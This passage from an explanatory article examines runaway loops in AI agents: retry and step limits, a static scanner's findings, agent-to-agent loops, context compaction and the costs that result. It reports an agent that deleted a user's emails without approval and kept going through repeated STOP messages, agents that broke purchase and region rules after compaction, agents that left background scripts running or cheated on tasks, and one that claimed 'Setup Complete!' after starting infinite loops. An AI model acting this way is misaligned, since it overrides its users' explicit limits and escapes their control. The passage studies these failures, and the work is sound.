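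Better error messages help with the faults that these measures miss. Google advises engineers to separate errors that a retry might fix from those it can't, and never to retry a permanent error or a malformed request. Web services already make a rough distinction with status codes, where the 400s usually mean a problem with the request and the 500s a problem with the server. AWS recommends retrying only the 500s, with an exception for resources that are still changing. Many tools discard the code and return a sentence such as "the request failed" to the model. A more useful result for the website agent would be "web-1 is running in Frankfurt, but the page check cannot reach port 8080; another server will not fix this".

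A tool can write such a message only if its author foresaw the fault, and some permanent faults look temporary. If someone misspells a server's address in a settings file, the program cannot find the server and reports a DNS failure (DNS is the internet's directory of names). The SDK classes DNS failures as transient, along with dropped connections, because they often are. It therefore makes three attempts by default, even though retrying cannot correct the spelling.

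AWS's current design for the SDK, which customers have to switch on until it becomes the default, also limits retries across many calls. The SDK starts with an allowance of 500 points and deducts 14 for each retry after a transient error. If every call fails, the allowance runs out during the 18th call, and from then on the SDK sends each request only once. Over 100 failed calls from an agent, this cuts the number of requests from 300 to 135. The number can't fall below 100, because the allowance never blocks the first request of a call, and the SDK treats each new attempt by the model as a new call.

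## Missing and misplaced stopping limits in agent code

Agent frameworks, the software packages that supply a ready-made harness, have limits that count new attempts by the model, which the AWS SDK's retry allowance does not count.

The default limits vary enormously, according to OpenAI's *Running agents*, Koog's *maxAgentIterations*, LangChain's *Graph API* and the documentation of CrewAI and Anthropic:

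| Framework | Default limit | What the limit counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK (JavaScript) | 10 | model calls in one run |
| CrewAI | 25 | iterations on one task |
| Koog | 50 | iterations in one run |
| LangGraph | 10,007 | super-steps in one run |
| Claude Agent SDK | none | turns |

LangChain's LangGraph runs an agent as a graph. Each node is a function, such as one that calls the model, and the edges determine which node runs next. Nodes that run in parallel share a super-step, while nodes that run one after another use separate ones. A basic agent needs one super-step to call the model and another to run the tools it requests, so the default limit on super-steps allows about 5,000 rounds. At five seconds a round, an agent that orders one server each time could run for about seven hours and order 5,000 servers, if the account's quota allowed it.

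Some developers probably expect a much lower limit. A Machine Learning Plus tutorial gives LangGraph's default as 25 steps. The current default is about 400 times that. LangChain suggests passing a higher value when a complex graph reaches the limit, but copying its example value of 1,000 would now lower the limit.

### What happens at the limit

When a run reaches its limit, OpenAI's SDK and LangGraph end it with an error. According to OpenAI, developers using the Python version of its SDK can supply a function that returns a prepared answer instead. A CrewAI agent tries to give the best answer it can as it nears its limit.

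An agent's final answer can hide that the run failed. LangChain's *Max Iterations*, from an older version of its software, gives an example in which an agent calls a tool named Jester twice and gets the same error both times. By default, the harness then returns "Agent stopped due to max iterations." With another setting, it calls the model one last time, and the model answers "Jester is the tool to use for this question". A program that reads only this answer cannot detect that the agent ran out of steps.

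An error is harder to miss, but it can prompt a retry. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer describes runs that hit the limit with some of the work apparently done. The developer's code caught the error and retried once, but got the same error. Code that retries after every such error puts the limited run inside another loop. The error also doesn't undo anything, so any servers the agent ordered keep running.

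### Turns, steps and actions

A turn limit does not directly limit the number of actions, because one turn includes every tool call that results from a model call, according to OpenAI's *Runner*. Under a limit of ten turns, a model could request fifty servers in the first turn. TanStack's *maxIterations*, which covers a different framework, warns that a single iteration can produce many parallel tool calls and recommends a separate check if those calls need a limit.

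LangGraph's super-steps are even harder to convert into actions. In the LangChain forum thread *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, the developer nirgi reported a run that made 17 model calls and 60 tool calls under a limit of 50. Another user worked out from the source code that the run had used only about 33 to 35 super-steps, because all the tool calls from one model reply share a step.

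The same user gave a formula for how many model calls fit under a limit. An agent without extra nodes can make half as many calls as the limit, or 25 for a limit of 50. Adding one node that runs at the start and another that runs before every model call reduces this to 16. A developer who adds a logging function might therefore shorten the agent's runs without changing the limit. The user recommended separate limits on model calls and tool calls, with the super-step limit set far above them as a last resort.

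Limits on recursion depth, meaning how many times in a row one process has started another, leave a different gap because they don't cap how many processes each one can start. Bubble's *Infinite recursion protection* describes such a limit for Bubble, a web application builder that long predates AI agents. Bubble terminates any workflow scheduled beyond a maximum depth. But if one workflow schedules a thousand others side by side, each is only one level deep, so the limit doesn't stop them.

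If a program starts an agent R times, with at most T turns per run and k tool calls per turn, the agent can make up to R × T × k tool calls. For one run of ten turns with four calls per turn, the maximum is 40. A turn limit limits only T, so the total number of calls has no maximum if the program can start any number of runs.

### An inner limit and an outer loop

The website agent from earlier can show how this happens. Suppose a company writes a small program that checks the page after each run and starts the agent again if the check fails:

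```
while not check_page():
    run(agent, "Deploy the site on a fresh server", max_turns=10)
```

If `check_page` has the wrong port again, the check always fails. Each run orders another server and ends after four turns, as under the restart rule described earlier, so the ten-turn limit never takes effect, and neither would a limit of five. After a hundred runs, the customer has a hundred servers. Replacing `while` with a loop that makes at most three attempts would cap the total at 30 turns, and this agent would create three servers.

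Hou and colleagues give nearly the same example in *When Agents Do Not Stop*. They consider a limit effective only if it constrains the path that repeats. By this standard, a turn limit on the inner agent is normally ineffective when the repetition comes from an outer evaluator, a program that judges the agent's work and sends it back.

Some frameworks reset the turn count themselves. A program using Anthropic's SDK can queue messages while the agent is working. If the agent reaches its turn limit with a message still in the queue, the SDK resets the count to zero and starts on that message. The spending total carries over, so a spending limit would stop a loop of queued messages that the turn limit misses. Docker's *Budget* describes a choice for its agents between one budget for the whole run and named budgets that individual agents opt into, but neither applies by default.

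### How IAL-Scan finds uncovered loops

Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan, a program to find such gaps in source code. They define an infinite agentic loop as a failure in which a feedback path repeatedly triggers costly or state-growing actions without an effective stopping limit. A state-growing action adds to something that accumulates from one pass to the next, such as the message history.

By this definition, an infinite loop may still end every time anyone runs it. Hou and colleagues count a path as a failure if nothing in the code forces it to stop, even if the model reliably produces a final answer after three passes. A runaway loop, by contrast, is one that has actually occurred during a run.

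IAL-Scan works on the code without running it:

1. It reads the project's Python files and records loops, model calls, tool calls, additions to stored data, exits and limits. It also applies rules for eight frameworks, because many agent loops do not look like loops in the code. In LangGraph, for example, a developer can connect two nodes in a circle with two calls to `add_edge`.
2. It builds a graph from these facts, with nodes for the loops, actions and stored data, and edges for the ways execution can move between them.
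3. It finds groups of nodes in which every node can lead back to every other, which mathematicians call strongly connected components. It also includes single nodes that lead back to themselves. At this stage it ignores exits and limits, since it is only looking for possible repetition.
4. It discards groups that never reach a costly or state-growing action, along with harmless patterns such as reading search results page by page.
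5. For each remaining group, it works out what decides whether the repetition continues, such as a model's output, a tool result or an error. It then looks for a limit that covers the whole path.
6. A language model, GPT-5.5 by default, examines the doubtful cases and filters out those that the code shows to be harmless.

One of the failures they confirmed is in bisheng, an open-source project. The function sends requests to a model from the Chinese company Moonshot and handles the model's web searches. In simplified form, it works like this:

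```
while finish_reason is None or finish_reason == "tool_calls":
    reply = call_model(messages)
    finish_reason = reply.finish_reason
    for call in reply.tool_calls:
        if call.name == "$web_search":
            messages.append(reply)
            messages.append(search_message(call))
        else:
            break
return reply
```

The model sets `finish_reason` to "tool_calls" whenever it requests a tool. If the tool is a web search, the function adds two messages to the history and calls the model again with the updated history. IAL-Scan represents this as a loop node that leads to a model call and an addition to the history, with an edge back to the start. It also records that the function exits the loop when `finish_reason` changes, but does not count this exit as a limit because it depends on the model's output.

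The `break` near the end exits only the inner `for` loop, so it doesn't end the outer loop. If the model requests a tool other than web search, the function adds nothing to the history. `finish_reason` is still "tool_calls", so the function sends the model the same messages again. Nothing in them shows that the request wasn't handled, so the model may well repeat it. A counter that ended the outer loop after, say, ten model calls would stop both kinds of repetition.

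Even a limit that the framework enforces might not stop a second confirmed failure, in NVIDIA's ai-virtual-assistant. A function there calls a model inside a `while True` loop. If the reply is empty, the function adds the message "Respond with a real output." and tries again. It takes a shared state and returns an update to it, as a LangGraph node does. If it runs as one, LangGraph counts the whole loop as one super-step, however many times the function calls the model.

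### What the scan found

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 agent projects from GitHub. The analysis in the first five steps produced 340 candidates in 264 projects, and the language model reduced these to 74 findings. Two of the researchers checked each finding independently, bringing in a third where needed. They confirmed 68 findings in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%.

| Pattern | Confirmed failures | Share | Projects |
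|---|---|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 | 25.0% | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls without a limit | 16 | 23.5% | 11 |
| Conversations between agents without a turn limit | 14 | 20.6% | 13 |
| Workflow loops without an effective limit | 9 | 13.2% | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the agent without a limit | 7 | 10.3% | 2 |
| Outer runners, delegation or evaluators | 5 | 7.4% | 4 |

The planner in a project called LiteRAG keeps asking a model for a plan until the program can parse the reply. The code discards parsing errors without counting them, so a model that always used the wrong format would keep the planner running indefinitely.

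Each failure can have several causes. A tool-controlled retry contributed to 41.2% of the failures, so a faulty tool result could keep the loop going. In 38.2%, the decision to stop depended on the model's output. Hou and colleagues also list the lack of a strong limit as a cause of all 68 failures, but that follows from how they selected them.

The code behind the six rejected findings did have limits, but in places that were hard to trace. One agent relied on its framework's default of three iterations, and two workflows had step limits or counters outside the loop. A person reviewing the code could easily miss these limits too.

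Hou and colleagues also tested whether a general coding agent could find these failures. They gave OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, up to three minutes for each of the 264 projects with candidates. It raised 140 alerts and found 50 of the 68 confirmed failures. A simpler method, which showed the model one file at a time, found 23. Codex used an average of about 142,000 tokens per project, compared with 4,200 for IAL-Scan, and hit the time limit or an error in 75 projects.

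This comparison favours IAL-Scan because the list of 68 contains only failures it found, so it could not miss any. When the researchers checked the extra alerts from Codex and the simpler method, they confirmed seven failures that IAL-Scan had missed. Codex might also have done better with more time. IAL-Scan's results vary between runs because its last step uses a language model. In two repeat runs, it found 64 and 60 of the 68.

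The 47 projects make up 0.7% of the sample, but the true share of projects with such failures is unknown. The researchers looked for missed cases only in the 264 projects where IAL-Scan had already found a candidate, not in the remaining 6,285. The sample also contains only public Python projects built with eight frameworks, so these failures could be more or less common in companies' private deployment agents.

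A clean result from IAL-Scan doesn't guarantee a low limit, because the tool can count a framework's default as coverage, and LangGraph's default is over 10,000 super-steps. IAL-Scan also doesn't look for faults that show only at run time. If an agent's tool searches the wrong AWS region, IAL-Scan might find an unlimited retry around the search, but it wouldn't find the wrong region.

The 68 failures are loops that could happen. Hou and colleagues examined code and did not report bills from any of the projects. The most common effects they list are the cost of model calls and overuse of the model service, each in 65 of the 68 failures. None of their categories covers servers left running in a cloud account. The study is therefore good evidence that published agents lack limits, but weak evidence about how often deployment agents run up cloud bills.

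### Loops between agents

Conversations between agents account for a fifth of the confirmed failures, and researchers have observed one such failure in practice. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave a group of agents email accounts, a chat service and the ability to run commands on their own machines. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave.

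The researchers got the idea of testing for loops from a false alarm. Two agents seemed to be replying to each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and took one down. It turned out that a user had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then tried to create a real loop.

The simplest attempt to cause a runaway loop failed. A researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed, and Ash stopped after about three minutes. In another test, Ash and a second agent, Flux, exchanged messages about their projects. Flux mistook its own messages for those of a twin, but recognized its mistake and ended the exchange after about six minutes.

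A loop started when a researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The conversation lasted at least nine days and had used about 60,000 tokens when the researchers wrote their paper. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, that would cost 60 cents. The agents also took on work nobody had requested, including designing a protocol for coordinating with each other.

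The two agents followed an instruction for more than a week because it had no stopping condition. The researcher had asked for this behaviour, so the case does not show that agents fall into such loops by accident. A turn limit on each agent's runs would probably not have helped, since every reply reached the other agent as a new message. A limit on total messages in the conversation would have stopped the loop.

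Some of the repetition did not involve the model. When a researcher asked Ash to update a file and watch it for changes, Ash started two infinite loops as background scripts and reported "Setup Complete!" During the long conversation, Flux scheduled a job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash. Such scripts and jobs can keep running after the agent's own run has ended, so a limit on the agent's turns doesn't stop them. A deployment agent could create the same problem by scheduling a job that creates servers.

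## Why written instructions do not stop the loop

Adding a rule to the agent's instructions is the easiest thing to try against a runaway loop, since it takes a minute and requires no code changes. But most such rules apply to one action at a time, and a loop becomes expensive because of the number of actions.

### Step rules and totals

Suppose an operator tells an agent to use no server above $3 an hour. Let c_i be the hourly price of the i-th server the agent orders. The rule requires c_i ≤ 3 for every i. After n orders, the account pays this much per hour:

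C_n = c_1 + c_2 + … + c_n

The rule limits the cost of each order but not the number of orders, so C_n can be as high as 3n. Enough permitted orders will therefore exceed any budget. For example, 17 servers at $3 an hour each exceed a budget of $50 an hour.

If a rule limits each server to $3 an hour and the agent orders 200 at exactly that price, an auditor checking each order would find no violation, yet the bill is $600 an hour, or $14,400 a day. A stricter price limit only delays the problem. At $1 an hour per server, the agent would still exceed a $50 hourly budget with its 51st order.

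A different rule would limit the total by letting the agent order a server only if the hourly bill, including the new server, stays within $50 (C_(n−1) + c_n ≤ 50). The agent can check this at every step too, and if it always obeys, the bill never passes $50. But it needs to know the current hourly bill, C_(n−1), which an order for a server doesn't contain. It also needs the rule in its context each time.

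### Nothing about repetition

Many instructions contain no rule about totals, because operators write rules for the actions that worry them. The DN42 agent's reported instructions, for example, covered git but not the number of servers.

Models can be very good at following visible rules. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models nine rules of the kind a company might set, including a ban on purchases above $100, and then asked them to do something each rule prohibited. No model broke a rule in 189 episodes while the rule was visible in the context. But an agent could obey the $100 limit and still spend $4,950 by making fifty purchases of $99.

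A rule against repetition is also hard to write, because an agent can vary its actions. *CocoaBench* (CocoaBench team, 2026) tested agents on 153 tasks that combine web search, coding and reading images. Its list of failures includes a category for infinite loops, in which the agent either repeats an identical action despite getting the same error or keeps adjusting small details of a plan that cannot work.

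An agent in the second pattern had to solve a nonogram, a puzzle in which number clues reveal a picture. It spent all 51 turns cropping and reading tiny parts of the image and never started solving the puzzle. Each crop may have been different, so an instruction not to repeat an action might never have applied.

### Costs the model cannot see

To obey a spending limit, an agent has to know what it has spent. Models are poor at estimating even the cost of their own text. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to predict how many tokens they would use on 500 real software problems. The models could inspect the code and run commands before answering, and each made three predictions per problem.

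The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, so even the best predictions accounted for only about 15% of the variation. All eight models underestimated how much they would use. Prediction is difficult partly because costs vary by chance. When the same model attempted the same problem four times, its most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as its cheapest.

The models were also bad at recognizing tasks they could not solve. All eight solved 230 of the problems, and all eight failed on another 100. A model that could tell the difference would have given up early on those 100, but the models generally used more tokens on them. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than half a million extra tokens per problem, while Kimi-K2 used about two million. Bai and colleagues suggest that models lack a reliable way to notice that a task is unsolvable. In the expensive runs, the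 models also went back to view and edit the same files more often.

These figures are for tokens, which the harness can count as it runs. A server's cost is harder for the model to track. In the earlier examples, `create_server` returns a name and an address but no price, so an agent with only those results could not apply a limit of $50 an hour.

The prompts in *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) give an idea of what a model would need. They include the price of a tool call, a total budget of $10,000 and the number of calls so far. In one version, the model has to work out how many more calls it can afford. If a call costs $50 and the model has made 120, it has spent $6,000 and can afford 80 more.

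A deployment agent's costs are harder to add up because servers keep incurring charges after the call that creates them. Ten servers at $3 an hour cost $30 in the first hour and $720 after a day, even if the agent makes no further calls. To calculate the total, the model would need each server's price and starting time, as well as the current time. It could not rely on the provider's billing data instead, because that data may be hours old.

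An agent that can see its costs may still not spend less. The DN42 agent used its running costs as a reason for the maintainers to hurry.

### When repeating is the correct reading

Even if the instructions limit the total to one working server per website, the website agent can still order a hundred servers when `check_page` has the wrong port. Every check fails, so the agent concludes that the website still has no working server. It then orders another because it was instructed to finish the deployment, and an agent that followed its instructions less faithfully might have stopped sooner and spent less of its operator's money.

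The agent can apply a rule only to what the tool results show about the account. Stronger wording, such as "It is critical that you never run more than one working server", has the same effect as the plain version, because the tool results indicate that the agent is complying.

CocoaBench holds agents to a higher standard. Its infinite-loop category includes loops caused by broken tools, on the grounds that the agent should have recognized the obstacle and reported it. This seems fair when an agent has read the same error ten times. Models also differ in how well they do this, with Kimi K2.5 more likely than GPT-5.4 to get stuck repeating calls after an unexpected tool result.

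Loops probably accounted for a fairly small share of the failures in these tests. Six models failed 712 of 918 attempts, and one of the six, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled the causes. Problems with tools and execution received 17% of the labels, and that category includes loops, websites that block automated visitors, and tool results that the agent made up.

The team's standard is harder to apply when a tool returns a false success, because the agent sees no obstacle to report. For example, `deploy_site` returned "deployed" for each extra copy of a website.

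### What a summary leaves out

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a long run approaches the limit, most harnesses have a model summarize the work so far, then replace the original text with the summary. Engineers call this compaction. If the summary omits a rule, the agent continues without it.

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta, described such a case in February 2026. Willison (2026), a software blogger, reproduced her posts and a screenshot. Yue had connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her email and asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This setup had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and by her account the agent lost the instruction.

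The screenshot shows the agent running commands to delete old emails in bulk, one of them with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, Yue asked what it was doing and then told it three times to stop, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", but it carried on. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

Yue's stop messages were also written instructions, and she sent them after the compaction, so the summary could not have dropped them. The screenshot doesn't show whether the model read them. Some harnesses queue new messages until the agent finishes its current work. If this one did, the agent would have kept deleting without seeing them.

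The explanation also relies on Yue's own account, and she was unsure about part of it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find, but thought she might have missed something. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only a reported attempt to delete emails. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026) reports that Yue called it a "rookie mistake".

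Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the case experimentally in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave an agent based on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, a mailbox and a similar instruction. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it and sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorize any deletion. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without approval afterwards.

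The summary had kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions that had lost the instruction (37%) and in 2 of the 25 that had kept it (8%). This supports Yue's explanation, though it cannot confirm what happened in her inbox.

Spending rules can disappear in the same way. In *Governance Decay*, the seven models together never broke the $100 purchase rule before Chen compacted the context, but broke it in 9 of 21 episodes afterward. They broke a rule that restricted database work to one cloud region in 7 of 21. Across all nine rules, the violation rate rose from 0% to 30%. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule after compaction, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 did so in 59% of episodes. Chen deliberately kept the compaction summaries short, which probably caused more rules to be lost.

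Compaction seems to remove limits more often than goals. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 requirements. Summaries dropped 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. If a summary keeps "deploy the website", which is in the first group, but drops "do not create more than two servers", which is in the last, the agent has reason to keep creating servers.

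The losses also build up over a long run, since each summary is based on the previous one. Salle and colleagues gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule, the tenth about two and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the request for a summary asked for constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73. Losing the rules did not explain the cheating in this experiment, however, because the agents began cheating before the first summary.

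Estimates of how many requirements are lost in summaries differ widely. Summaries kept about 81% of the requirements in the real coding sessions but only 17% of those that Wang and colleagues inserted into long conversations. Their test was harsh because they mostly used smaller models and often placed one short rule at the start of 100,000 tokens of unrelated text. With 10,000 tokens, some summaries kept about 90%. A deployment agent that has been looping for hours is closer to the 100,000-token case.

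Some instructions survive because the harness reloads them. Chen found no increase in violations when the rule was in the system message, a block of standing instructions that the harness does not summarize, but an increase of 50 percentage points when the same rule came from a user's message. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Anthropic's coding agent reloads its main project file after compaction but reloads rules stored in subfolders only when it next opens a matching file. The harness does not reload a spending rule that an operator types into the chat.

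### When earlier attempts disappear

A summary can also omit what the agent has already done. The CocoaBench paper describes an agent that had to compare drug trials across 47 research papers. When its early findings dropped out of the context, it noted that they were missing and fetched the same data again. It was still doing this when the run ended at turn 71.

Chen, Singh and colleagues measured how much such records matter in *DeLoop* (2026). They define a loop as a tool call that exactly repeats an earlier call and gets the same result. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, looped in 29% of its tasks when it could see its full history and in 57% when the harness compacted the history into a summary. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro looped much less often than Qwen with its full history, but its rate nearly tripled with compaction.

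To isolate the cause, the researchers took 300 points in Qwen3-8B's runs and prepared two versions of the context for each, one with the record of the latest completed call and one without it. The model repeated the call 3% of the time with the record and 49% of the time without it. For an agent that has just ordered a server, that record might be the line "server web-1 created".

A new session removes the whole record at once, which is why the restart rule described earlier led the agent to place its first order again.

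### Repetition that feeds on itself

Keeping earlier tool calls in a model's context doesn't always prevent it from repeating them. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model called the same tool with identical arguments at least three turns in a row in 12.4% of its samples. The model may have misunderstood the results. Having the call in its context may also have made it more likely to write the call again, since language models tend to continue patterns in their input.

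In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested whether recording a failed call makes a model more likely to repeat it. Gumaan computed how likely each of six very small models was to write a call that was bound to fail, before the attempt and after the harness had recorded the call and its error message. Among four possible calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 6% to 54%. Recording the same failure twice typically made the exact call about 28 times more likely than recording it once.

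Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. Most of the effect remained, so it came mainly from the text of the call rather than a misreading of the error. Adding "do not repeat a call that has already failed" to the instructions did not measurably change the probability.

These results may not apply to the models that run deployment agents. The largest model tested had 1.7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and within each family the effect was weaker in the larger model. Gumaan calculated the model size at which the effect would reach zero but warned against relying on the estimate.

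*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) provides related evidence from larger models. It describes self-conditioning, in which a model makes more errors after seeing its own earlier errors. The test was a long series of simple steps, such as looking up a number and adding it to a running total. Prompting the model to check its work did not fully solve the problem, but showing it only the most recent turns helped. According to the summary in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), larger models had the same problem, but it disappeared when models reasoned before answering.

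An agent that reasons before each call may therefore be much less prone to this kind of repetition. But reasoning can also loop. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) found that a model becomes more confident in a passage with each repetition. That kind of loop mostly wastes tokens, since a model that is still reasoning has not yet made its next call.

When a harness deletes failed calls from the context, the model can repeat them more often. Gumaan tested this with a half-billion-parameter model on 24 tasks, and the share of failed actions that repeated an earlier failure rose from 31% to 80%. Deleting the failure gave the model the same context as before, so it made the same choice again. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong brought the share down to 16%, although with so few tasks this could be chance.

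### A loop that no model call contains

An instruction can affect only what the model writes when the harness calls the model. In the earlier program that restarts the agent whenever `check_page` fails, the `while` statement causes the repetition, and that statement is not part of any context.

Some harnesses are designed to keep the model working after it tries to stop. Salle and colleagues used one for PaperBench, a test in which agents reproduce research papers. If the model replied without requesting a tool, the harness sent it a message to take the next step, adding that there was plenty of time left. The designers did this because agents tended to give up too early. But a similar harness would keep a deployment agent running after the model had decided it had done enough.

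Another model in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* kept announcing that it would stop. At turn 71 it again wrote "I am giving up". A rule telling the agent to give up after repeated failures would not have helped, because it was already trying to.

### What newer models and better rules achieve

Written rules should work well enough if, in each round of a loop, the agent has the same probability q of noticing the problem and stopping, independently of the other rounds. It then takes an average of 1/q rounds to stop, and the chance that it continues for n rounds is (1 − q)^n. If q is only 10%, the loop lasts ten rounds on average, and the chance of reaching 200 is less than one in a billion. Under these assumptions, a rule that makes the agent slightly more alert would make long loops extremely rare.

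Models seem to be getting better at avoiding loops. In *TIDE* (2026), larger models repeated themselves significantly less than smaller ones from the same family. When Chen, Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to prefer the action that had eventually got it out of a loop, the share of tasks with loops fell from 57% to 6%, and the model needed about a third as many steps.

However, their definition of a loop covers only calls that return the same result. If an agent orders a second server and reads "server web-2 created", the result is new, so the order doesn't count as a loop. The measured rates and the training therefore don't directly address the repetition that costs a cloud customer the most.

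A visible budget can also change what an agent does. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, built a tracker that adds a note after each tool result, stating how many calls the agent has used and how many remain. They report that Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved similar accuracy on difficult web research questions at 31.3% lower cost. That figure compares runs with different limits:

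| Setting | Limit per tool | Accuracy | Searches per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tracker | 100 calls | 12.6% | 14.24 | 9.9 cents |
| No tracker | 10 calls | 10.3% | 7.87 | 5.2 cents |
| Tracker | 10 calls | 12.8% | 8.48 | 6.8 cents |

With the same limit of ten calls, the agent with the tracker spent about 31% more than the agent without it. It also got better answers, so the extra money was well spent. The tracker helped the agent use its budget, while the harness limited spending by ending the run when a tool's calls ran out. The note included an instruction to "make the best use of the available resources". Showing a deployment agent its remaining budget might therefore lead it to order more servers.

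Reminders had clearer benefits. When Wang and colleagues repeated the user's instruction after compaction, unapproved deletions occurred in 13 in 100 sessions, down from 30. In Gumaan's 24 tasks, the instruction not to repeat failed calls raised the success rate from 42% to 58%, although it did not clearly reduce repetition. None of these experiments tested "stop after three failures", but a capable model would probably follow such a rule most of the time if both the rule and the failures were in its context.

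The calculation with q is too optimistic because the rounds of a real loop are not independent. If the rule has dropped out of the context, or a tool falsely reports success, whatever kept the agent from stopping in the last round will probably also keep it from stopping in the next. Suppose q is 50% in 999 runs out of 1,000 and zero in the other. Almost all of the 999 runs stop within a few rounds, but the run with a q of zero never stops, and it produces the large bill.

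Consider a well-written rule: "Stop after three failures, or when the servers cost $50 an hour." It would deal with some causes of a loop and not others:

| Why the loop continues | Would the rule help? |
|---|---|
| The instructions set no limit on totals or repetition | Yes |
| The model cannot see the running bill | The limit on failures still works, but the limit on cost needs a current figure from a tool or the harness |
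| A tool returns a false result | Yes if it falsely reports failure, but not if it falsely reports success |
| A summary or a new session removes the rule or the earlier attempts | No, unless the harness restores them |
| Repetition in the context makes more repetition likely | Perhaps, though a similar rule had no clear effect on very small models |
| The harness keeps starting the model again | No |

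Restoring a lost rule is fairly easy. Wang and colleagues built a program that preserved more than 90% of the user's constraints by collecting them and adding them to each summary. In *Governance Decay*, reinserting the rule after compaction brought violations back to zero. In both cases, code outside the agent's reasoning kept the rule in place.

Restoring the rule does not stop the loop if the failure count resets with each run. Under the `while` program, the agent sees only one failed check and knows about only one server per run, so it never reaches three failures or notices the total cost. After a hundred runs, it has followed the rule every time, but its hundred servers, at $3 an hour each, cost $300 an hour, six times the limit in the same rule.

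## What a loop costs and who pays

A runaway loop can produce two bills. The model's provider charges for the text the model reads and writes, and the cloud provider charges for whatever the agent has created. Both bills can grow much faster than the number of passes through the loop.

### The cost of the model

Model providers charge by the token, with one price for input (what the model reads) and a higher one for output (what it writes). The model has to read the whole context again at every turn. Suppose the context starts at s tokens and each turn adds d more, mostly the tool request and its result. The model reads s tokens on the first turn, s + d on the second and s + (n − 1)d on the nth. Over n turns, the total input is:

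ns + d(1 + 2 + … + (n − 1)) = ns + dn(n − 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of n, so in a long run, doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the input.

Caching reduces the price because the provider stores the part of the context it has already processed and charges less when the model reads it again. The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed* gives the discounted price on Bedrock, AWS's service for renting models, as a tenth of the usual input price. *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) gives the same 90% discount for OpenAI.

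The table assumes that the context starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 per turn, and that input tokens cost $3 per million. Anhaia gives that price for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*. With caching, each token costs the full price once and a tenth of it afterwards.

| Turns | Total input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
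| 10 | 145,000 | $0.44 | $0.09 |
| 100 | 5.95 million | $17.85 | $2.08 |
| 500 | 129.75 million | $389.25 | $40.30 |

Caching makes the squared term ten times smaller but doesn't remove it, so a long loop reaches the same cost as it would without caching after about three times as many turns (√10 ≈ 3.2). Caching works only while the beginning of the context stays the same and the stored copy hasn't expired. If a harness puts the current time at the top of every request, each request costs the full price. Output adds little here. At $15 per million tokens, 300 output tokens a turn would cost $2.25 over 500 turns.

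If the harness compacts the context from 200,000 tokens to 20,000 whenever it fills up, the model reads about 110,000 tokens per turn on average, and the total cost then grows in proportion to the number of turns. At one turn every ten seconds, the loop costs about $2,850 a day without caching and $310 with it.

An agent can also spend a lot while adding almost nothing to its context. *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day*, by the software consultancy Relux Works, describes agents that wait for something by repeatedly checking on it, rereading hundreds of thousands of tokens each time. With a context of 300,000 tokens, one check costs 90 cents, or 9 cents with caching. Checking once a minute for eight hours would cost $432 without caching or $43 with it. Relux Works examined 3,808 of its own Codex sessions and found that 52 of them had used half of all the input tokens. These 52 ran in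 a mode that restarts the model almost immediately after each turn, and they averaged about 72 times as many tokens as the others, though some of those tokens may have gone toward useful work.

Ordinary tasks cost far less. Dolezal (2026), in *How 20 Vercel AI SDK tickets drove the agent cost gap*, compared two coding agents on the same 49 tasks from an open-source project. Claude Code cost an estimated $44.00 and Codex $27.29, or about 90 and 56 cents per task, successful or not. The figures come from Dosu, a company that sells software for coding agents.

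### The cost of what the loop leaves behind

If every pass leaves a server running, the cloud bill grows with the square of the number of passes too. Suppose each pass takes h hours and begins by creating a server that costs c dollars an hour. After n passes, the first server has run for n passes, the second for n − 1 and the last for one. The total cost is:

ch(n + (n − 1) + … + 1) = chn(n + 1)/2

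Here is the bill for an agent that creates a $3-an-hour server every five minutes:

| Time since the loop began | Servers | Total cost so far | Cost of each further hour if the agent stops now |
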